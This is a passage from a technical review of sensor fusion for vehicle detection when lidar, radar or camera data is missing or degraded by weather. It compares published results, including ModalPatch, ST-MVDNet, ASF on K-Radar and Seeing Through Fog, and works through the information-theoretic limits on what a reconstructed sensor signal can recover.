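| MEFormer | 71.5 | 45.4 | 59.0 | 27.9 | 44.1 |

On average, ModalPatch raised mAP by 4.70 points at a 10% rate, 11.14 at 30% and 11.93 at 50%. It slowed the detectors from 5.3 to 4.9 frames per second. It is one of the few methods tested on both reconstruction and detection. For UniBEV at a 50% rate, predicting from past frames reduced the error in the rebuilt features and raised mAP from 35.5 to 42.0. The exchange between sensors reduced the error further and raised mAP to 46.3.

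The gains from ModalPatch for CMT and MEFormer are probably overstated. Both detectors can run without any data from a failed sensor, but in this test they received arrays of zeros. The CMT in the test scored only 0.3 from cameras alone, while CMT with masked-modal training reaches 38.3. Weighting CMT's scores after that training by how often each combination of sensors occurs gives a rough estimate of about 55 at a 30% rate, even if it finds nothing in frames where both sensors are missing. The same calculation gives 51 for UniBEV, slightly above the measured 48.9. Compared with a CMT trained this way, the gain from ModalPatch might be 4 or 5 points instead of 16. The 7.7-point gain for UniBEV is a better guide, because UniBEV was built and trained for missing sensors.

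The test also covers only brief losses. When each frame has an independent 30% chance of failing, an outage lasts 1.4 frames on average, and at 50% it lasts 2. If the lidar stops permanently, the memory holds only the network's own predictions after six frames. It has no record of a vehicle that arrives after the failure, so only the other sensor can detect that vehicle.

Even brief losses are hard to repair with a single sensor. When UniBEV had only lidar and lost half of its frames, mAP fell from 58.2 to 23.9, and prediction from past frames raised it to 36.6. With only cameras, mAP fell from 35.0 to 13.5, and prediction raised it to 24.8. The method therefore recovered 37% of the loss for lidar and 53% for cameras. Lidar features may be harder to predict, but the test does not establish the reason.

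### Lidar and radar

*Robust 3D Object Detection from LiDAR-Radar Point Clouds via Cross-Modal Feature Augmentation* (Deng, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes the closest experiment with lidar and radar. Its detectors, trained on the View-of-Delft dataset, use one sensor while driving but generate features that resemble the other's. For a radar detector, the first stage of training builds a separate detector for each sensor. The second stage adds a matching loss, which is the distance between the features the radar detector generates and the lidar features of the same object.

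Shrinking both sensors' features to the same constant minimises the matching loss but makes the features useless. Deng and colleagues prevent this by requiring the shared features to be good enough for detecting objects. The network also has to match features from the same object. Lidar and radar points rarely lie in the same spot on a car, so the network first moves every point towards the estimated centre of its object and then matches lidar and radar points that are close together. Without this shift, the lidar detector's AP for cars fell from 57.9 to 28.9.

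| Input while driving | Training | Car AP | Pedestrian AP | Cyclist AP | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Radar only | 31.2 | 32.5 | 60.7 | 41.5 |
| Radar | With lidar as guide | 32.2 | 40.4 | 68.7 | 47.0 |
| Lidar | Lidar only | 57.9 | 29.4 | 68.3 | 51.9 |
| Lidar | With radar as guide | 58.8 | 56.3 | 78.2 | 64.4 |

The radar and lidar rows use different IoU thresholds, so only rows with the same sensor are comparable. The mAP gains of 5.5 and 12.5 points come almost entirely from pedestrians and cyclists, while cars gained about one point in each direction. Deng and colleagues say the radar gain was small because about a quarter of the cars had no radar points to generate features from. On the test set, their radar detector scored 32.3 for cars, below the 35.9 of PointPillars, an older and simpler design.

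Some of the gains also came from training with the other sensor, which improved the layers that process the points. When Deng and colleagues removed the generated features but kept these layers, mAP still rose by 2.5 points for radar and 8.3 for lidar. *CLLAP* (2026) similarly uses lidar for training, converting large amounts of unlabelled lidar data into artificial radar data to pretrain radar and camera networks.

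This experiment shows what a detector with one sensor can learn from the other, but not what happens to a fusion network when a sensor fails. No published study appears to have trained an autoencoder on lidar and radar and then tested vehicle detection with each sensor removed, against single-sensor baselines. ST-MVDNet comes closest. It trains on blank inputs to match a teacher network's boxes, but it does not reconstruct sensor data. The thesis, the RoboDrive entry and ModalPatch all tested detection with sensors missing, but they used cameras and lidar.

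The results from cameras may not carry over to radar. An image shows a vehicle's outline and type but leaves its distance uncertain, while radar measures distance well but shows little of the vehicle's shape or type. A network that rebuilds lidar data from radar therefore has to estimate the shape, and on nuScenes, where many vehicles have few or no radar points, it would often have almost no data to work from.

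### A code that decodes to the wrong scene

A car's software can also treat bad sensor data as good, and an autoencoder then encodes a scene that does not exist. *Towards Self-Supervised High Level Sensor Fusion* (Khan, Schön and Wenzel, 2019) describes this problem in the CARLA simulator. Its network steers a car using a camera image and a depth map, which gives the distance of every pixel much as a dense lidar would. An encoder compresses the image into 64 numbers, from which a decoder can rebuild a map of road, vehicles, pavement and so on. A second network reduces the depth map to five numbers, and the steering layers use all 69.

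The training included simulated failures. In 30% of the samples the depth map was blank. In another 30% the network received an image from a different moment, so that it would learn to cope with a wrong code. All training data came from clear noon conditions. The test compared the steering error at clear noon with the error in rain at sunset.

| Working sensors | Clear noon (error × 1,000) | Rain at sunset (error × 1,000) |
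|---|---|---|
| Camera and depth | 7.8 | 19.1 |
| Depth only | 13.4 | 13.8 |
| Camera only | 15.7 | 32.7 |

At noon, the two sensors together did best. In the rain, the error was lower with the camera off than on, because the encoder's 64 numbers decoded to a map that did not match the road ahead, and the steering layers still used them.

The network had an extra layer meant to assess the state of each sensor, and its training included images from the wrong scene. Those images were also taken at noon in clear weather, so their codes were normal, but for other scenes. The code of a rainy image was probably unlike any that the layer had learned to reject.

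The experiment measured steering, not detection, and its depth maps came straight from the simulator, so rain did not degrade them as it would degrade real lidar data. But current detectors still have the same weakness, which *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (2026) describes as feature leakage, where features from an unreliable sensor distort the shared top-down map. An autoencoder can help only if the network receives a signal to stop using the bad data and rebuild it.

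## Theory: what no fusion method can recover

Even a good autoencoder, switched on as soon as a car's lidar fails, can rebuild the lidar signal only from the radar, earlier frames and what it learned in training about streets and cars. It has no access to the light that the lidar would have received at that moment. Information theory turns this into an exact limit that holds for any network. But current radar-only detectors probably fall well short of that limit, so a rebuilt signal can still improve detection.

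### The limit and its proof

Let Y be the vehicle's state, such as its position, L the lidar data and R the radar data. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about the state before any measurement, in bits, and H(Y | R) is the average uncertainty that remains given the radar data. The difference is the mutual information, I(Y; R) = H(Y) − H(Y | R). One bit of mutual information roughly halves the range in which the vehicle may be.

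With both sensors, the chain rule of information theory gives

I(Y; L, R) = I(Y; R) + I(Y; L | R).

I(Y; L | R) is the information about Y that lidar adds to the radar data. A lidar failure removes that amount and leaves I(Y; R).

A network might try to make up the difference with a rebuilt lidar signal L̂ = g(R), where g is any function of the radar data. Applying the chain rule to R and L̂ in both orders gives

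I(Y; R) + I(Y; L̂ | R) = I(Y; L̂) + I(Y; R | L̂).

L̂ comes entirely from R, so it adds nothing to R, and I(Y; L̂ | R) is zero. R and L̂ together are therefore worth no more than R. Information also cannot be negative, so I(Y; R | L̂) is at least zero and

I(Y; L̂) ≤ I(Y; R).

This is the data processing inequality. It also holds if g adds random noise, as diffusion models do, because that noise is independent of the vehicle. Training g does not avoid this limit, because its weights come from other scenes and do not change with what is on the road in the current one.

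A simpler argument applies to detection scores such as AP, which do not measure information. A network that rebuilds lidar from radar and runs a fusion detector on both takes in only radar data and outputs boxes, so it is itself a radar-only detector and cannot beat the best possible radar-only detector on any score. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove the matching result for yes/no classification, that the best possible classifier never makes fewer errors on processed data than on the raw data.

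### An example with one car

Suppose lidar and radar both measure a car's sideways position, with independent, normally distributed errors. In this invented example, the standard deviation is 0.05 m for lidar and 0.4 m for radar. The sensors' precisions (1/σ²) are 400 and 6.25, which add up to 406.25, so the best combined error is 1/√406.25, or about 0.0496 m, barely better than lidar alone. Without lidar, the error is 0.4 m, about eight times as large.

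An IoU threshold of 0.8 allows a sideways shift of 0.28 m. With radar alone, an otherwise correct box fails that threshold about 49% of the time, compared with about 18% for a threshold of 0.65 and about 4% for 0.5. No network can lower these failure rates using the same single radar reading unless it has other information about where the car is likely to be.

The loss in bits depends on how uncertain the position was before any measurement. If its standard deviation was 2 m, the two sensors together supply 5.33 bits and radar alone supplies 2.35. I(Y; L | R) is then 2.98 bits, which is about three halvings of the standard deviation, or the factor of eight. I(Y; R | L) is only 0.01 bits, so losing the radar removes almost no information. In dense fog, the lidar may receive no echo from the car, and losing the radar is then the greater loss.

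### Shared, unique and complementary information

Choi, Jeanselme and colleagues (2025), in *ICYM2I*, use a finer split, which an earlier group of information theorists developed. It divides what two sensors reveal about Y into four parts:

I(Y; L, R) = shared + unique to lidar + unique to radar + complementary.

Shared information is available from either sensor, unique information from only one, and complementary information only from both together. Without the lidar, the radar still provides the shared information and its own unique information, but the lidar's unique information and the complementary information are lost.

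In the example of the single car, lidar and radar share 2.35 bits, 2.97 bits are unique to lidar and 0.01 are complementary. Nothing is unique to radar, because adding noise to the lidar reading would imitate this radar perfectly. Real radar has unique information, since it measures speed directly and can detect cars that fog hides from lidar.

Two inputs carry complementary information when together they provide information that neither provides alone. For example, let Y be 1 when exactly one of two random bits is 1. Neither bit alone helps predict Y, but the two together determine it. Similarly, a radar echo may come from a vehicle or from a vehicle's mirror image in a wall. Lidar data that show the wall can help settle which it is, even if they contain no trace of the vehicle. Without lidar, a network loses this check, and the radar data alone cannot replace it.

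Choi and colleagues developed their method for estimating these parts from incomplete recordings, which can easily lead to wrong estimates. In one test they generated 10,000 examples of the puzzle and deleted the second bit and the answer with a probability of 20% if the first bit was 0 and 80% if it was 1. In most of the remaining examples the first bit was 0, which makes the answer equal to the second bit. The second bit therefore looked like a good predictor, scoring 0.80 where guessing scores 0.5. Weighting each remaining example by 1 divided by its probability of being kept brought the score back to 0.49.

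A driving dataset that leaves out the frames in which snow disabled the lidar would have a similar bias, because it would measure the lidar's value mostly in good weather. The correction assumes that the recorded data show the cause of the lidar failure, as when snow is visible in the camera image. If the cause was a temperature that nobody logged, the method has no guarantee. It also assumes that the lidar sometimes works in the same conditions, because otherwise there are no complete frames to give extra weight. The split covers only two sensors, and Choi and colleagues tested it on logic puzzles, videos, memes and heart disease, not on driving.

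### Two bounds on the loss

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes for Robust Multi-Modal Models in the Face of Missing Modalities?*, turn the lost information into a range of error rates. They write Γ for what the missing sensor would have added, which is I(Y; L | R) for a lost lidar. They call all of Γ "complementary", although in the four-part split it also includes the information unique to lidar. If Y is one of K classes, the error rate of the best possible classifier without lidar satisfies, in bits,

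[H(Y | L, R) + Γ − 1] / log₂K ≤ error ≤ 1 − 2^−(H(Y | L, R) + Γ).

Setting Γ to zero gives the range with both sensors. In an invented example, the road is divided into 64 strips and the classifier names the strip that contains the car. Half a bit of uncertainty remains with both sensors, and losing the lidar adds 2.5 bits. The best error rate is at most 1 − 2^−0.5, or 29%, with both sensors and at least (0.5 + 2.5 − 1)/6, or 33%, without lidar, so even the best classifier must make more errors without lidar.

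The bound is loose, since the error without lidar could be anywhere from 33% to 88%. It is also uninformative when the task is only to detect whether a vehicle is present. With two classes, log₂K is 1 and the remaining uncertainty is at most 1 bit, so the lower limit is never above zero. For a continuous quantity within a fixed range, such as a position, Li, Du and colleagues show that the extra squared error is at most a constant times Γ.

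The bound describes the performance of the best possible predictor, which a trained network may not reach. It also assumes that the mix of scenes is the same with and without lidar, which is more realistic for a random electrical fault than for a failure caused by sleet.

Experiments by Li, Du and colleagues fit the idea of a ceiling. On AVE, a set of short videos showing 28 kinds of events, an ordinary network trained on sound and pictures identified 13.1% of events when the pictures were missing, while a sound-only network identified 35.2%. They also trained a network on each input separately, averaged the two and fine-tuned the result with one input sometimes missing. It reached 36.3%, only about one percentage point above the sound-only network.

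*Evidence of Absence* (Xu and Sankar, 2026) derives a similar limit for a car that uses microphones to detect approaching vehicles its cameras cannot see. For presence and rough direction, the bound is like the one above. For bearing and speed, the paper uses Fisher information, J, which measures how precisely the data determine a quantity. For a bell-shaped error with standard deviation σ, J is 1/σ². The variance of an unbiased estimate is at least 1/(J_sound + J_vision) with both sensors and at least 1/J_sound with sound alone. At run time, no method can recover the information that only vision provides.

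The mathematics does not depend on the kind of sensor. Putting in 6.25 for radar and 400 for lidar gives the 0.4 m and 0.05 m of the example. The proof does require that the two sensors' errors be independent given the vehicle's true state, and that the data vary smoothly with that state. It also takes the blocked view as given. Xu and Sankar note that heavy rain can break the independence by dirtying the lens and raising the background noise at once. Sleet that covers both a lidar and a radar would do the same.

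The limit on variance also applies only to unbiased estimates. A trained network has usually learned which positions are common and biases its estimates towards them, which can reduce its average error.

### Why filling in a signal can still help

With only radar input, no fusion method can do better than the best possible radar-only detector, but existing radar-only detectors may be far below that limit. Sound-only results on the AVE videos show how large such a gap can be. The small network reached 35.2%, while a model with a large encoder pretrained on other data reached 85.6% by using information in the same recordings that the small network had missed.

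A network can narrow the gap by learning regularities from training data. Suppose it has learned where the lanes run and that cars usually keep within 0.3 m (one standard deviation) of the lane's centre. This knowledge has a precision of 1/0.3², or 11.1. Added to the radar's 6.25, it lowers the error from 0.4 to 0.24 m and the failures at the strict threshold from 49% to 25%. The result stays within the limit, because the limit already accounts for what is typical of roads. An autoencoder trained to rebuild lidar scans might learn such patterns where a detector trained on a small set of labelled boxes does not.

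Turgeman and Tirer work this out for a simple case. Each of two classes forms a bell-shaped cloud in a space of d dimensions, and the classifier assigns a new sample to the nearer class average, which it estimates from N labelled examples per class. Its error rate is approximately

Q(√S / √((d/(2S) + 1)/N + d/(4SN²) + 1)),

where S measures how well separated the classes are and Q(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds x. For S = 4, d = 10,000 and N = 500, the error is 14.3%. A processing step that shrinks the data to 1,000 dimensions, but keeps the direction in which the classes differ, lowers it to 3.7%. The best possible classifier makes 2.3% errors. With 50,000 examples per class, processing helps only slightly, from 2.4% to 2.3%. A computer can learn this kind of processing from unlabelled data, as an autoencoder does. The benefit is therefore largest where labelled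 data are scarce, and the Oxford dataset has only about 7,000 labelled training frames.

Processing can also put information in a form that a limited network can use. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines usable information as the improvement in prediction that a given family of models can get from the data. An encrypted message contains the same Shannon information as the plain text, but a reader without the key can use almost none of it, so decryption creates usable information. Similarly, a rule that can only compare radar speed with one threshold cannot separate parked cars at 0 m/s from moving ones at −10 and +10 m/s, but it can if it is given the absolute speed. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that such a step makes existing information easier to use without adding any.

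The same reasoning explains why filling in features helps a fusion network that is already trained. The made-up unit that computes c + 2l − 4 from a camera feature and a lidar feature gives 0 for a car when the lidar is blank. If another network estimates from the camera that l is probably 3, the unit outputs 3 again. The estimate adds no information, since it comes from the same camera, but it gives the later layers the kind of input they were trained on. Turgeman and Tirer say this benefit is trivially expected. A detector retrained for the missing sensor needs filled-in features much less.

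Past frames can add information because they contain real measurements. A lidar frame recorded just before the failure is not a function of the current radar data, so the inequality does not rule this out. The frame becomes less useful as the car moves. In the example, the assumed uncertainty in the car's sideways speed is 0.3 m/s. The table shows how much each source helps when the only current data is a single radar reading.

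| Available to the detector | Sideways error | Fails IoU 0.8 | Fails IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working lidar and radar | 0.05 m | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Radar alone | 0.40 m | 49% | 4% |
| Radar and knowledge of lanes | 0.24 m | 25% | under 0.1% |
| Radar and lidar from 0.5 s ago | 0.15 m | 6% | under 0.1% |
| Radar and lidar from 1 s ago | 0.24 m | 25% | under 0.1% |
| Radar and lidar from 2 s ago | 0.33 m | 40% | 1% |

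After two seconds, most of the benefit at the strict threshold has gone. The same fading limits ModalPatch, which predicts features from earlier frames.

Qian and colleagues tested both past frames and reconstruction, using a smaller version of MVDNet and averaging over clear and foggy tests. Adding earlier frames raised AP from 85.9 to 87.3 at an IoU of 0.5 and from 62.3 to 65.5 at 0.8. For reconstruction, they trained a network to turn radar and fogged lidar data into clear lidar data, then ran a lidar detector on the result. Its AP was 85.3 and 63.5 at the same thresholds, better than the lidar-only version (82.7 and 62.4) but worse than fusing the features directly (87.3 and 65.5). They attribute the shortfall to the radar's coarse angular resolution, lack of height information and ghost images. The rebuilt scan can also lose radar details that a direct fusion network would have used.

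### Testing the limit on ST-MVDNet

The most surprising result in the training experiments was that ST-MVDNet scored 70.6 without lidar, while a radar-only detector scored 43.3. Li and colleagues describe the training as forcing the student to recover the features of both sensors from one. The student cannot literally do this for anything that only the lidar measures.

At test time, the network received radar data and a grid of zeros, so it acted as a radar-only detector. If the measurement is right, the best possible radar-only detector scores at least 70.6 on these frames, and the one that scored 43.3 was at least 27 points below the best possible score.

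Another pair of runs in the same paper supports the same conclusion. Without lidar, ST-MVDNet scored 70.6 after training on clear and fogged lidar, but only 61.7 after training on clear lidar. The radar data in the test were identical, so the difference of about 9 points came purely from training.

Dividing the AP at 0.8 by the AP at 0.5 gives a rough estimate of the share of detected vehicles that are placed within the strict limit, which is about 85% for ST-MVDNet and 59% for the radar-only detector. To close that gap, the sideways error in the example would have to shrink from about 34 to 19 cm. The radar's angular step size alone does not rule this out, because an error spread evenly over one step, 50 cm at the edge of the scored area, has a standard deviation of only 14 cm. Blur and ghost images would add to the error.

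The most likely explanation for the gain from filling in is that the teacher helped the network make better use of its radar data. Familiarity with blank input is not enough to explain the gain, because MVDNet with blank inputs and human labels reached only 44.5. Past frames cannot explain it, since the radar-only detector had more of them. Precise positions cannot explain it either, since both detectors trained on boxes that people drew on lidar points. Xu and Sankar describe the same limit for sound, where a teacher with vision can help the sound network use its own data more fully but cannot add what only vision measures.

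### Confident and wrong

A rebuilt lidar signal can look as precise as a real one. In the example, suppose a decoder fills in the missing lidar reading with its best guess, which is the radar reading. A fusion layer that treats this guess as real lidar gives it a precision of 400 and reports an error of 0.05 m, but the true error is still 0.4 m. The layer's 95% interval, about ±0.10 m, would contain the car's real position only 19% of the time.

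The correct calculation considers every lidar reading that the radar allows:

p(Y | R) = ∫ p(Y | L, R) p(L | R) dL.

The best way to fill in missing lidar is to run the fusion on many possible lidar readings and average the results, weighting each by how likely its reading is given the radar. In the example, this gives an error of exactly 0.4 m, the same as using radar alone. Even the best way of filling in therefore does no better than a perfect radar-only detector. A decoder that outputs a single reading leaves out the spread between the possible readings, which causes the false confidence.

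Learned regularities can mislead in the same way. The network that has learned about lanes is more accurate on average, but when a car straddles the line, 1 m from its lane's centre, the estimate moves 64% of the way back to the centre. The estimate is then 0.64 m off, while its predicted error is still 0.24 m. This matters because other cars especially need to locate a car correctly when it is changing lanes.

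False evidence in the remaining sensor has a similar effect. In one of Qian and colleagues' foggy scenes, the radar input caused MVDNet to detect a vehicle that did not exist. Xu and Sankar found that sound from a hidden car seemed to come from wherever the junction's walls reflected it, whichever side the car was on. Their system therefore reports only a rough direction while the car is out of sight.

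A blank input can also create false confidence that the road is empty. If there is a 10% chance of a vehicle on some stretch of road and a working lidar misses 1% of vehicles, a scan that detects nothing lowers the chance to 0.1%. A failed lidar misses every vehicle, so its blank output carries no information and the chance should stay at 10%. A network that treats the blank grid as a normal scan underestimates the chance by a factor of about 90. Xu and Sankar avoid this error by including the camera's miss rate, which they measured at 4% with a clean image and up to 97% under heavy noise. The higher the miss rate, the less weight their method gives to the absence of a vehicle in the image.

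*Calibrating Multimodal Learning* (2023) finds that classifiers usually become more confident when one input is removed, and proposes an extra training loss that penalises such increases. The penalty makes sense on average, since losing data cannot reduce average uncertainty, but an increase in confidence can be justified in a single frame. If radar alone gives a 90% chance of a vehicle and a doubtful lidar scan lowers it to 60%, removing the lidar should raise it back to 90%.

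A detector's uncertainty is calibrated when its reported probabilities match real frequencies, so about 70% of the boxes with a confidence of 70% should contain a vehicle. In the example, a calibrated detector would report a 95% interval of ±0.78 m after a lidar failure. Where the radar cannot distinguish a car from a van, the detector would report both possible sizes and their probabilities. Where no working sensor reaches, it would report that the road is unobserved.

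Xu and Sankar show that calibration is possible with one sensor missing, but that it fails easily. They adjusted their risk scores to match how often a hazard was present in other recordings, which reduced the average gap between stated and actual risk from 0.167 to 0.034. The adjustment also worked well at a junction it had not been fitted to. When the car was moving, however, the system detected only 29% of hidden vehicles, compared with 88% when the car was stationary.

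The scores in the earlier sections do not measure any of this. AP uses confidence only to rank a detector's boxes, so halving every confidence would leave it unchanged. ST-MVDNet's 70.6 without lidar could come with sensible confidence scores or greatly exaggerated ones.

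## Tests on recordings from fog, rain and snow

In the experiments so far, researchers blanked, thinned or delayed the data themselves. Real weather usually weakens a sensor's data without cutting it off, often in only part of its view, and the network receives no signal that this has happened. In recordings from bad weather, radar matches lidar mainly in heavy snow. Lidar performs better in most other weather, and in one dataset it does better even in dense fog, because the radar there provides so little data. Researchers can also use the recordings to test whether a network can identify which sensor to rely on. Several networks designed to do this outperform ordinary fusion, but few studies check whether they rely on the right sensor.

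### Seeing Through Fog

*Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues, 2019) uses recordings from 10,000 km of driving in Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland. The car carried lidar, radar, ordinary cameras, a thermal camera and a gated camera. A gated camera sends out a flash of infrared light and opens its shutter only when light reflected from a chosen distance returns, so it records little of the light that fog scatters back. The team labelled about 5,500 frames from clear weather, 4,000 from snow or rain, 1,000 from light fog and 1,000 from dense fog (defined as visibility below 100 m). Because they had so few frames from dense fog, they trained only on clear weather and kept the bad-weather frames for testing.

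In fog with visibility below 50 m, the lidar's measured range was at most 25 m. Qian and colleagues had simulated a range of 15 m for fog of about that density, so their simulation was harsher than the real conditions but fairly close to them.

The detector draws boxes in the camera image. It projects every sensor's data into that image, exchanges features between the sensors at several depths, and weights them by entropy, a measure of how varied the data are. For a patch of 16 by 16 pixels the entropy is

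ρ = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the 256 pixels that have the value i. The entropy is 0 if all pixels are the same and 8 bits if they all differ. Fog turns a camera image an even grey and removes lidar echoes, and both lower the entropy. The network converts the entropy into factors between 0 and 1 and multiplies the sensors' features by them. The team also dropped sensors at random during training and set their entropy to zero, so this is dropout training with a built-in signal that a sensor is off.

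The table gives AP for cars at the middle of three difficulty levels.

| Detector | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Snow or rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar only | 8.5 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 11.0 |
| Lidar only | 57.3 | 54.8 | 25.2 | 52.3 |
| Camera only | 75.8 | 78.5 | 78.3 | 74.4 |
| All sensors, joined at the start | 76.6 | 78.2 | 69.2 | 73.7 |
| All sensors, joined near the end | 78.0 | 78.7 | 68.5 | 75.3 |
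| Repeated exchange, no entropy | 80.3 | 81.1 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Repeated exchange with entropy | 85.6 | 88.0 | 81.5 | 83.7 |

In dense fog, the lidar-only detector loses more than half of its score. The two ordinary fusion networks drop by 7 to 10 points and score far below the camera-only detector, a failure similar to those with blank inputs. The network with entropy weights still scores 3 points higher than the camera-only detector.

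Bijelic and colleagues also measured entropy directly, in a chamber filled with fog of known density. The entropy of the camera and lidar data fell as the fog thickened, while fog had little effect on the radar and the gated camera. This is good evidence that entropy falls as a sensor's signal weakens. However, the entropy weights add 4.2 points in dense fog and 5.3 in clear weather, so much of the gain in detection probably has nothing to do with recognising bad weather. Entropy also measures how varied the data are, not how accurate, so an empty stretch of road has low entropy even when the lidar works perfectly, and false echoes from snowflakes could raise it.

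The radar never scores higher than the lidar here, even in dense fog. It reports at most 100 targets per scan and doesn't measure height, which is needed to draw boxes in a camera image. The radar's score rises in fog because the scenes are simpler, with fewer cars and larger gaps between them. Comparing any detector's scores across weather types is therefore risky, and it is safer to compare two detectors in the same weather.

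### ASF: one network for every combination of sensors

Paek and Kong built their 2025 network, ASF, to work with any combination of camera, lidar and 4D radar. It is unrelated to the ASF that won the RoboDrive track for missing sensors.

1. A separate encoder for each sensor produces a top-down map with 0.4 m cells. The researchers trained each encoder on its own beforehand and then froze it.
2. The network cuts each map into patches of 2 by 2 cells. A small set of layers for each sensor converts its patches into vectors in a common format, a step that the paper calls unified canonical projection.
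3. For each patch, attention compares a learned vector, the query, with the camera, lidar and radar vectors for that place and mixes them according to how well they match.
4. A normalisation step brings the mixture to a similar scale whichever sensors contributed, and a single detection head outputs the boxes.

In outline, the third step is

fused feature = Σ wₛ vₛ, with w = softmax(q · kₛ),

where q is the query, the sum runs over the available sensors s, and kₛ and vₛ come from sensor s's vector for the patch. Suppose the query matches the camera with a score of 0, the lidar with 2 and the radar with 1. The softmax gives them weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. If the car's software reports that the lidar is off, the softmax runs over the other two and gives 0.27 and 0.73. If ice covers the lidar window and no report arrives, the network depends on the lidar's own features to lower its score.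 With a score of 0 in place of 2, the weights become 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58, so the blocked lidar still supplies a fifth of the mixture. UniBEV's fixed weights could not respond to the ice at all.

Each ASF query attends to only three vectors, those for its own patch, whereas CMT's queries attend to every patch of every sensor. This makes ASF fast, at 20.5 frames per second with lidar and radar, against 5.0 for 3D-LRF on the same hardware. The drawback may be that lidar and radar echoes do not always fall in the same patch. On the View-of-Delft data, *ESAFusion* finds that about half of the grid cells with radar points have no lidar points. ASF's larger patches and its encoders, which spread information between neighbouring cells, should reduce this problem.

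The training loss covers every combination of sensors:

L = Σ (classification loss + box loss), summed over 7 combinations.

The combined loss extends MEFormer's training on every sensor combination in every step to three sensors, which gives seven combinations: each sensor alone, the three pairs and the complete set. With all sensors working, this loss raised AP for sedans from 77.5 to 79.3 and for buses and trucks from 60.2 to 60.4. The published comparison does not include single-sensor scores without the loss, so its effect when a sensor is missing is unknown.

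### K-Radar results by weather

The table below gives 3D AP for sedans at an IoU threshold of 0.3, from one trained ASF network with different sensors switched on. It covers the area up to 72 m ahead and 16 m to either side.

| Sensors in use | All | Normal | Fog | Rain | Sleet | Light snow | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4D radar | 47.3 | 40.7 | 84.4 | 41.0 | 45.9 | 66.1 | 56.5 |
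| Lidar | 73.0 | 73.0 | 92.9 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 86.0 | 54.5 |
| Lidar and radar | 77.3 | 77.7 | 95.5 | 71.0 | 74.4 | 91.0 | 65.4 |
| Camera and radar | 52.7 | 49.1 | 84.6 | 44.6 | 46.0 | 66.5 | 57.2 |
| Camera and lidar | 76.4 | 78.3 | 93.4 | 69.4 | 64.2 | 87.3 | 57.1 |
| All three | 79.3 | 78.8 | 93.7 | 72.9 | 74.2 | 91.2 | 65.8 |

In normal weather, the full network's score falls by 30 points without lidar and by half a point without radar. In sleet, it falls by 28 points without lidar and by 10 without radar. In heavy snow, losing either sensor lowers the score by just under 9 points.

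In heavy snow, radar alone outperforms lidar alone, but only narrowly for sedans. For sedans, ASF's radar-only mode scores higher than lidar at an IoU of 0.3, both in 3D and in bird's-eye view, but lower on both at 0.5. For buses and trucks, radar scores higher on all four measures, for example 51.2 against 37.8 in 3D at an IoU of 0.3. In sleet, rain and fog, lidar scores higher for sedans on every measure.

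Paek and Kong show that the heavy-snow result is partly due to snow building up on the lidar and blocking its forward view. K-Radar's fog seems to do the lidar little harm. The lidar-only score is 20 points higher in fog than in normal weather, which suggests thin fog, easy scenes or both. The radar-only score is also 16 points higher in heavy snow than in normal weather. Since snow does not improve radar, this suggests that the scenes differ in difficulty between weather conditions.

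ASF's headline scores again cover only sedans and come from a narrower area, a corridor reaching 6.4 m to either side. At an IoU of 0.5, the network scores 87.2 in bird's-eye view and 73.6 in 3D in this corridor, compared with 74.5 and 52.9 in the wider area. The corridor matters most to a car that is about to brake, but scores from it are weak evidence of how well the network detects vehicles approaching from the side.

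The table below gives bird's-eye-view AP at an IoU of 0.5 in the corridor. RTNH, the detector released with the K-Radar dataset, was trained separately for each sensor. According to *ESAFusion*, 3D-LRF (2024) also has a gate that depends on the weather, and L4DR (2025) fills in each sensor's data from the other's before weighting their maps.

| Detector | All | Normal | Fog | Rain | Sleet | Light snow | Heavy snow |
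|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTNH, radar | 36.0 | 35.8 | 44.8 | 30.2 | 34.5 | 63.9 | 55.1 |
| RTNH, lidar | 66.3 | 65.4 | 83.8 | 73.7 | 48.8 | 78.5 | 48.1 |
| 3D-LRF, lidar and radar | 73.6 | 72.3 | 86.6 | 76.6 | 47.5 | 79.6 | 64.1 |
| L4DR, lidar and radar | 77.5 | 76.8 | 89.7 | 78.2 | 59.3 | 80.9 | 53.8 |
| ASF, lidar and radar | 87.0 | 86.2 | 90.8 | 88.8 | 78.2 | 88.6 | 71.0 |
| ASF, all three | 87.2 | 86.7 | 90.8 | 88.7 | 78.3 | 88.3 | 70.9 |

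Here too, radar scores 7 points higher than lidar in heavy snow, though RTNH's lidar version scores higher on the other three measures. Among the fusion detectors, L4DR scores slightly lower than radar alone in heavy snow, and 3D-LRF slightly lower than lidar alone in sleet. ASF scores well above both single sensors in every column.

Part of ASF's lead may come from better encoders or training rather than its handling of weak sensors, since it also leads by about 10 points in normal weather. However, its lead over L4DR grows to 19 points in sleet and 17 in heavy snow. ASF's single-sensor results are for the wider area and RTNH's are for the corridor, so the paper has no single-sensor baseline for ASF with a missing sensor.

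Paek and Kong also tested damage that the network was not told about. With a damaged camera, ASF scored 77.6 for sedans in the wider area, against 77.3 with the camera switched off, so the bad images did no harm. This was a mild test, because a working camera adds only 2 points. In a harder test, which removed the lidar's forward returns, ASF scored 58.9, about 6 points more than with the lidar switched off, perhaps because some useful lidar points remained. The figures for single weather types are less certain, since two tables in the paper give 52.3 and 65.4 for the same sleet test.

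The paper maps the attention weights for individual scenes, and in these maps the radar's share grows when the lidar's forward view disappears. It does not measure how often the weights favour the right sensor across the dataset.

### Weighting by distance

Palladin, Dietze and colleagues (2025), in *SAMFusion*, fuse lidar, radar, an ordinary camera and a gated camera, using the Seeing Through Fog recordings. Attention blends the cameras with the other sensors. For lidar and radar, the network adds a weight that depends on distance. Lidar gets a share f of the combined map and radar gets 1 − f, with

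f = e^(−(d/2σ²)²),

where d is the distance from the car and σ is learned. If 2σ² came out at 40 m, lidar would have 78% of the weight at 20 m and 11% at 60 m.

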